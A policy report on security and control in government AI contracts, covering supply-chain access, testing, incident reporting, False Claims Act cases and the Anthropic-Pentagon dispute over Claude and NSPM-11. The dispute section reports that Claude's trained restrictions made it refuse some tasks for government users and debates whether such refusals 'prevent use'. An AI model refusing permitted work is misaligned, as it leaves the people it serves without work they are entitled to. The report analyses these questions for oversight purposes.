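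Section 1513 could have a similar gap. It applies to companies that have a contract or other agreement with the Pentagon to develop, deploy, store or host AI. Suppose the Pentagon bought an AI service from OpenAI that ran at Abilene. OpenAI would clearly be covered, but Oracle, Crusoe and the firm guarding the gate might have no agreement with the Pentagon. The new rules would then bind them only if OpenAI had to pass its duties on to them. Freshfields expects the rules to cover companies deep in the supply chain. Until the rules exist, an agency could ask for a list of every company whose staff have badges, keys or administrator accounts, and for the right to inspect or reject any of those companies. The list should also include the countries where those staff work, which would reveal an arrangement like Microsoft's digital escorts.

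### Paperwork and real attacks

A company can pass a security assessment and still be easy to steal data from. The Pentagon seems to share this worry. In July it asked contractors whether self-assessments had improved their security or were "performed only for compliance purposes", in questions reproduced by the SBA Office of Advocacy. Redspin's *Reforming CMMC RFI* recommends less paperwork and more proof that security measures work, with independent checks reserved for the riskiest information and contracts. Redspin sells assessments, but its advice would reduce the number of companies that need one.

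The paperwork is still useful, as long as officials don't treat it as proof that the security is in place. An agency needs a list of who should have access to test whether a company has removed former employees' access, and prosecutors need a written promise to show that a company broke it.

Covert tests and red teams check directly whether security works. An agency can use covert tests like those at federal buildings on other staff too, for instance by having an inspector phone the help desk and ask for a new password. These tests are cheap enough to repeat hundreds of times, which gives the agency a failure rate that it can compare between sites and years. A red team is a group of hired attackers who spend weeks or months trying to reach a particular target by any permitted route. It can show how several small faults combine, as they did at Y-12. However, the agency cannot tell from a single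 success how likely the next attacker is to succeed, and a failed attempt may only mean that the team was not very good.

A red team from CISA broke into a federal agency's network in 2023, and the agency failed to notice for about five months. An assessor reading the agency's monitoring policy would probably have missed this weakness. Governments should therefore test their own agencies as well as their suppliers.

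Testing requirements for contractors vary widely. FedRAMP requires a yearly penetration test, an authorised attempt to break in, for services of moderate or high sensitivity. CMMC requires one only at Level 3, which is suspended. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress has barred the Defense Secretary from eliminating certain red teams, the Pentagon's own testers, without first giving Congress a certification.

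Security tests used to be expensive enough to justify running them rarely. AI models can now take over a simulated network cheaply, so an agency may soon be able to afford an automated attack every week and reserve human testers for trying to get in physically or through staff. The contract has to permit these attacks. In a shared data centre, it also has to protect the other customers, who have not agreed to an attack on machines they use.

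### Officials able to judge the work

Test results help only if agency staff can understand them and insist on fixes. In 2023 GAO found that the Pentagon had no department-wide guidance on buying AI and had not defined its AI workforce. More recently, GAO found that four agencies were not systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases, according to the Wilson Center. One of the four was the General Services Administration, which negotiates AI deals for the whole government. Officials buying AI may therefore repeat their colleagues' mistakes.

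These findings concern purchasing in general and do not show that the systems were insecure. But the problems they describe make an agency less likely to notice that a contract lacks a right to inspect, or to understand an assessor's report on how a supplier stores model weights. Companies can usually pay people with the skills to do this more than the government does.

Congress has ordered the Pentagon to set up a team to assess its AI models. The team's assessment method is due by June 2027 and its first round of assessments by January 2028. Basumallik and colleagues point out that these assessments are required only for systems with at least 500 users a year. A powerful model with 40 intelligence analysts as users could be exempt, even though it may hold the most sensitive files.

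A small team of permanent agency staff who can read the logs, choose the tests and refuse to approve a payment would probably do more good than another certificate. The agency does not need to match a supplier's whole security department, as the State Department showed when its own team caught the 2023 email theft.

### Reporting an incident

A defence contractor must report a cyber incident within 72 hours of discovering it. Echelon Risk + Cyber, a security firm, notes that the suspension of CMMC did not change this. The contractor must also keep copies of the affected systems for at least 90 days and let the Pentagon examine them if it asks.

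The 72 hours start only when the company discovers the incident, so a company with poor monitoring may never have to report anything. The clause also defines a cyber incident as something done through computer networks, so a stolen drive or a forced door may not count. An agency using an AI data centre should add both to the incidents that the contract requires the company to report. A thief can copy a whole model long before 72 hours are up, so the agency should also ask for an immediate phone call about any suspicious transfer, followed by the full report.

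### False claims

An agency can withhold payment, end a contract or decline to extend it, and the government can bar a company from new federal contracts, usually for up to three years. These penalties are hard to use against a supplier that the agency cannot quickly replace. The government can also sue under the False Claims Act, which penalises false statements made to obtain federal money. A company that loses can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. Employees who know about the fraud may sue on the government's behalf and usually keep between 15% and 30% of the money recovered.

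The Justice Department has used the act against poor cybersecurity since 2021. The figures below come from its announcements.

| Organisation | Settlement | Main allegation |
|---|---|---|
| Aerojet Rocketdyne (2022) | $9 million | Misrepresented its cybersecurity in defence and NASA contracts |
| Penn State University (2024) | $1.25 million | Did not meet requirements in 15 defence and NASA contracts |
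| MORSECORP (2025) | $4.6 million | Left a false self-assessment score in place |
| Raytheon and Nightwing (2025) | $8.4 million | Used a non-compliant network for work on 29 defence contracts |
| Illumina (2025) | $9.8 million | Sold agencies genetic sequencing systems with weak software security |
| Georgia Tech Research Corporation (2025) | $875,000 | Gave the Pentagon a false score and lacked basic protections |

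MORSECORP, a defence contractor in Massachusetts, admitted the main facts in its settlement, although a settlement alone does not prove the allegations. Under the Pentagon's scoring system, a company starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each requirement it has not met, so the lowest possible score is −203. MORSECORP gave itself 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 a consultant it had hired put the true score at −142, which was 246 points lower. The company did not correct the figure until June 2023, three months after the government demanded documents.

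Such scores have become more important since July because they are now the Pentagon's main evidence about most contractors. Byte Back warns that they could become "Exhibit A" in an investigation.

The act probably deters large companies better than small ones, because large companies have more employees who might report them. Nine cybersecurity settlements in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025 came to more than $52 million, which is little compared with the hundreds of billions of dollars the Pentagon spends on contracts each year. If a company would save $1 million by skipping security measures and pay $4.6 million if caught, it profits on average from skipping them when the chance of being caught is below about 22%.

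The act also doesn't cover honest incompetence, because the government has to show that the company knew its statement was false or avoided finding out. Recovering money also takes years. The Raytheon allegations covered 2015 to 2021, and the settlement came in 2025. By then an intruder would have had years to use anything taken from the network.

### When the contract ends

When the contract ends, the supplier should return the agency's data in a usable form and then delete its own copies. Besides the original files, an AI supplier may hold logged prompts and answers, back-ups, search indexes built from the documents, and a model trained on them. The model may have memorised parts of the files, so the supplier should hand over or destroy the model's weights. White House purchasing guidance of April 2025 tells agencies to write contracts that bar suppliers from training commercial models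 on non-public government data without the agency's consent. Without this clause, an agency may be unable to remove its information from a product the supplier is selling to others.

Nobody can prove that a supplier has kept no copy. If the agency encrypts its files from the start and keeps the keys itself, it can later make every encrypted copy unreadable by destroying the keys. This does not help with anything the supplier copied while the files were decrypted for the model to process, unless confidential computing kept them hidden from the supplier's staff. To address those unencrypted copies, the agency can ask for a signed statement of deletion before it makes the final payment. If the statement is false, the government may be able to sue under the False Claims Act.

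As soon as the work stops, the agency also has to close the supplier's accounts, collect its badges and cancel its remote connections, including those of subcontractors.

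## Who is in control when a supplier both runs and secures a government AI system?

An agency with a good exit clause in its contract may still be unable to leave its supplier because it relies on that one company for too much. The same supplier can own the AI model, run the data centre, watch it for intruders and tell the government when something goes wrong. The head of the agency remains legally responsible, but may need the supplier's staff, equipment or permission to deal with a problem.

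### One supplier with several jobs

Giving one company several jobs has some advantages. The company that built a system usually knows best how to repair it, and splitting the work can cause confusion, as it did at Y-12.

The drawback is that the supplier judges its own work. After the 2023 theft of government email, for example, Microsoft investigated its own service and was slow to correct a mistake in its public explanation.

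A supplier that finds a break-in may also have a financial reason to hide it. Suppose reporting the break-in would cost the company $50 million in lost business, while hiding it would cost $150 million if the government found out. With a 20% chance of discovery, the expected cost of hiding it is:

20% × $150 million = $30 million

A supplier loses less by staying silent about a break-in unless the chance of discovery is above one third. Its managers have other reasons to be honest, including the risk of prosecution. In 2022 a jury convicted Uber's former security chief, Joseph Sullivan, of obstructing a federal investigation by concealing a data breach. But an agency is safer if it can find break-ins without the supplier's help.

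A government agency's threat to leave a supplier is less effective when switching is slow and expensive. Staff build their software and working habits around one product, and a new supplier may need years of security checks. ProPublica reported in 2024 that Microsoft had given federal agencies free security upgrades for a limited time. According to former employees cited in the report, the company expected agencies to find it hard to switch once they had to pay. Microsoft said it was only responding to an urgent government request for better security.

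### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes how a contract led to a dispute over control of a government AI system. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. Anthropic got a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon can select and attack a target without a person's decision.

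In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage government systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger, while the second treated it as essential to national security.

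Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. The Pentagon and some other agencies had up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do business with Anthropic. Within hours, OpenAI had a contract to process classified information. OpenAI had also negotiated limits on use, but they left room for interpretation, according to *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth Calls Claude a Security Risk*.

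The Pentagon then formally designated Anthropic under two laws. Anthropic (2026) explained in a court brief that it had to challenge the designations separately, so one dispute went to two courts.

### Why the courts disagreed

Lin temporarily blocked one designation in March. On 27 August, she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that officials had illegally punished the company for criticising them, and that Hegseth had no legal power to ban contractors from all dealings with it.

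Her ruling also describes how much control Anthropic had over Claude once the military was using it. A Pentagon memorandum had warned that the company could disable the model or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation, a claim the government later backed away from. According to undisputed evidence, Anthropic could not see the military's prompts, or access, alter or shut down a deployed model. It could supply a replacement model, but the Pentagon and the cloud providers would test it first. The ban on surveillance and autonomous weapons existed only as a promise in a contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it.

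On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026). The majority was more concerned about how Anthropic trained Claude. The company builds restrictions into the model, which had stopped it from doing some tasks for government users. The judges also cited a disagreement over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao had called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

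The court's majority rejected Anthropic's free speech claim because the company had criticised military uses of AI for years without losing work, and the Pentagon acted only when Anthropic refused a contract term. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, concluding that the law did not authorise the "supply chain risk" designation, according to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

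The wording of the two laws may explain part of the disagreement. The law before Lin covers sabotage by "an adversary", while the law before the appeals court covers manipulation by "any person". The judges also read the evidence differently. Lin found that one set of refusals happened because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and that Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. The dispute over the overseas operation seems to have started with an Anthropic executive's comment to a software supplier. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

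Lin's evidence on remote control is persuasive. The appeals court's concern about trained behaviour is reasonable but hard to limit to one company, because other leading developers also train their models to refuse some requests. The government conceded to Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

### Where the dispute stands

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed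 rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though that is a small number to base a forecast on.

The Pentagon has replaced Claude. On 5 March it had given itself 180 days to do so, until 1 September. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that on 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, said about 90% of the classified work had moved. *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, said the change was complete and had not affected operations. Palantir supplies the Pentagon's Maven system, which had used Claude, so Sankar was well informed but also had a commercial interest in pleasing the Pentagon.

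Anthropic made the move easier by offering to keep supplying its models at "nominal cost", with help from its engineers, for as long as the transition took and the government allowed. An agency might not get such help from a supplier that had gone bankrupt or wanted to make leaving difficult.

Some of the harm fell on other companies. Lawyers advised contractors to consider giving up Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. The effect on the military's work is harder to measure. Michael told reporters that Maven users preferred the newer OpenAI models. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home accomplished as much as four hours on government systems. The official blamed missing features, such as the ability to build agents, more than the choice of model.

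The government has not cut all its ties with Anthropic. Lin's order cites news reports from April that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using the company's Mythos model.

### Who should decide how the military uses a model?

The government argues that elected leaders and the officers under them should decide how the country defends itself. Voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. Commanders also need to know in advance that their equipment will work. Michael told the court that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. Thayer (2026), who had filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty such an arrangement creates. If every supplier set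 its own limits, what a military unit could do might depend on whose model it had.

Amodei accepted that the military makes military decisions. His argument was partly about engineering, because Anthropic had trained and tested Claude and did not think it reliable enough to choose targets by itself. He also argued that the law on surveillance was not written for AI, which can combine far more information about Americans than earlier tools could. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

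A government's promise to use a model only lawfully is also weaker than it sounds, because the government may interpret the law in secret, as the US did for the phone records programme that Snowden exposed.

The government has good reason to insist on control during an operation, because a supplier's refusal in the middle of a battle could get people killed. If the supplier refuses a use before signing a contract, officials have time to find another one. Both sides should therefore settle any limits before the military starts to rely on the model. The need for control does not justify punishing a company for declining to sell. Even Lin, who ruled against the Pentagon, said it was free to choose a different supplier.

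That solution fails if every leading developer refuses the same use, because a few companies would then be setting military policy. It also fails if none refuses, because the only limit would then be the government's own reading of the law. In Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, former NSA official Vinh Nguyen argues that Congress should set the limits. Its rules would apply to every supplier and survive a change of president.

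### NSPM-11's answer

In June, while both cases were in progress, Trump signed NSPM-11, the memorandum that also deals with help for AI companies' security. It orders national security agencies to ensure, through contracts "or other means", that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, or prevent its use. The agencies must also ensure that no company can "materially modify" such a system without the government's knowledge and approval.

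The memorandum also tells agencies to use a wide range of suppliers and gives them 120 days to change their purchasing processes so they can quickly bring in models from several companies. It does not require every office to keep a second model ready for every task.

Officials must, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that have repeatedly shown a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with these policies. This applies to subcontractors too. Agency heads may grant waivers of up to a year when national security requires it. The government can end a contract because the supplier broke it or for its own convenience, so a company could lose a contract without having broken it.

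The rule on disabling systems is difficult to apply literally. A company that runs a data centre can always turn off the power. A contract can forbid this and impose a penalty, but the company could still do it. To remove that ability, the government would have to run the machines itself or have a second site that the company could not access. A model trained to refuse certain requests could also count as a way to "prevent use", and the memorandum does not specify how much refusal is acceptable.

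### Security patches and emergency shutdowns

NSPM-11 does not define "materially", so it is unclear which of a supplier's frequent software repairs would need approval. It is also unclear whether a supplier may be able to disable a system if the government approves, or must not be able to do so at all. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) applies the approval rule to disabling, degrading and modifying alike but omits "materially", so under that version even a small repair might need approval. If approval took a week, intruders would have that long to exploit a flaw the supplier already knew how to fix.

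An agency could deal with most of these cases in the contract:

| Supplier's action | Effect | Possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing a flaw in the server software | Usually none on the model's answers | Approved in advance, with immediate notice and a way to undo it |
| Restarting machines to install the fix | A short interruption | Agreed hours, with another site taking over |
| Changing the filters or standing instructions | The model may start refusing different requests | Approval after testing |
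| Replacing the model | Any answer may change | Full testing, with the old model kept ready |
| Cutting the connection during a theft | Users may lose the service | Automatic above a set limit, unless an official on duty overrides it |
| Stopping service because of an objection to a mission | Users lose the service | Forbidden |

The hardest of these cases is a theft in progress, because the supplier may not have time to ask the agency's permission before cutting off the system. But cutting off a system that is helping to track incoming missiles could do more harm than the theft. The agency has to decide for each system whether the theft or the cutoff would be worse, and rehearse the decision with the supplier.

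The memorandum required a classified annex within 90 days, by 3 September. The annex may answer some of these questions, but only people with clearance can read it.

### What the public can find out

Much of the evidence about these systems is both secret and commercially valuable. US freedom of information law exempts confidential business information, and a 2019 Supreme Court ruling made the exemption easier to use. A supplier can therefore ask an agency to withhold even an unclassified security report as a trade secret.

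Courts get involved only if somebody can sue. Anthropic knew about the ban and could pay lawyers, but it received the papers behind the designation only after going to court. Lin found that the government's whole explanation was a four-page memorandum. People whose records a military AI system had searched would probably never know. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the plaintiffs could not show that the government had probably monitored them. Judges are also reluctant to interfere in wartime. When the appeals court refused in April to pause the Pentagon's ban, it said it did not want to manage how the Pentagon got AI "during an active military conflict", MeriTalk reported.

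NSPM-11 requires agency heads to report waivers to two White House advisers but not to Congress. Senator Elizabeth Warren has demanded hearings, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*. Journalists have also lost some access to the Pentagon, because most major news organisations gave up their press passes in October 2025 rather than accept new restrictions on reporting.

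The memorandum forbids unlawful surveillance and holds commanders and agency heads accountable for obeying the law. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, calls the memorandum's assurances about rights "lip service". Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, thinks the language on accountability is good but doubts that people will trust this White House to follow it. Outsiders and most members of Congress don't have enough information to check whether it does.

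The small number of suppliers makes it harder for an agency to stay in control. An official who wants a second opinion on one company's model may have to ask a competitor or a business partner. An agency that changes models also still depends on its other suppliers. The Pentagon removed Claude from Maven, but it still depends on Palantir for Maven itself.

### Ways to reduce the dependence

A government-owned facility would do the most to stop a supplier from cutting off service, because the government could keep a copy of the model there and control the power, the network and the guards. Nevo estimated the cost of full-scale secure sites at tens of billions of dollars, though a site that only ran finished models could be much smaller. The government would have to keep buying new chips and would still need companies to supply better models. Owning the site also does not guarantee control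 if a contractor runs it, as one does at Livermore.

Using several suppliers is quicker. Michael now calls the Pentagon's reliance on a single model a mistake. But each new supplier needs testing and vetting, and each one that handles the agency's files is another place from which they can leak. Suppose each supplier has a 5% chance of becoming unavailable in a given year and a 2% chance of leaking the files, and that these events are independent. With three suppliers:

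Chance that all three become unavailable: 0.05³ = 1 in 8,000

Chance that at least one leaks the files: 1 − 0.98³ ≈ 5.9%

The agency is much less likely to lose its service but almost three times as likely to have a leak. The risk of losing service falls by less if all three models run in the same company's cloud. The agency could limit the risk of a leak by giving the reserve suppliers only test data until it needs them.

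Under escrow, a third party holds a copy of the product and releases it to the customer if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops providing the service. Software buyers have used it for decades. For an AI model, the escrow package would need to include the weights, the software that runs them, instructions and the legal right to use them. The agency would also need suitable chips and people who could run the model. The copy would go out of date within months unless the supplier kept replacing it. It would also give thieves another target, so the escrow company would need security as good as the developer's, and developers would probably charge a lot for the risk.

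Another remedy is to have one organisation run the system and another watch it for intruders. In the earlier example, if a separate monitor raised the chance of discovery from 20% to 60%, the expected cost of hiding a break-in would be $90 million, more than the cost of reporting it. The monitor must receive the logs directly, because an operator that chooses which logs to send can hide its own mistakes. The agency has to pay for a second team and settle disputes between the two organisations. This arrangement also gives more people access to the system. In 2020 Russian hackers got into about nine federal agencies through an update to SolarWinds software, which the agencies used to monitor their networks.

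All of these remedies need officials who understand the technology. NSPM-11 directs agencies to use special hiring and pay powers, train their staff and set up a reserve of outside experts. These experts may work for the companies they have to judge, so they should not replace an agency's own staff. Twenty specialists at $400,000 each, including overheads, would cost $8 million a year, or 8% of the maximum Anthropic could have earned each year from its Pentagon agreement. Federal pay limits may make them hard to hire even if the money is available. Without such people, an agency could still have to ask the supplier what to do, even if it owned the building, held a spare copy of the model and received every log.
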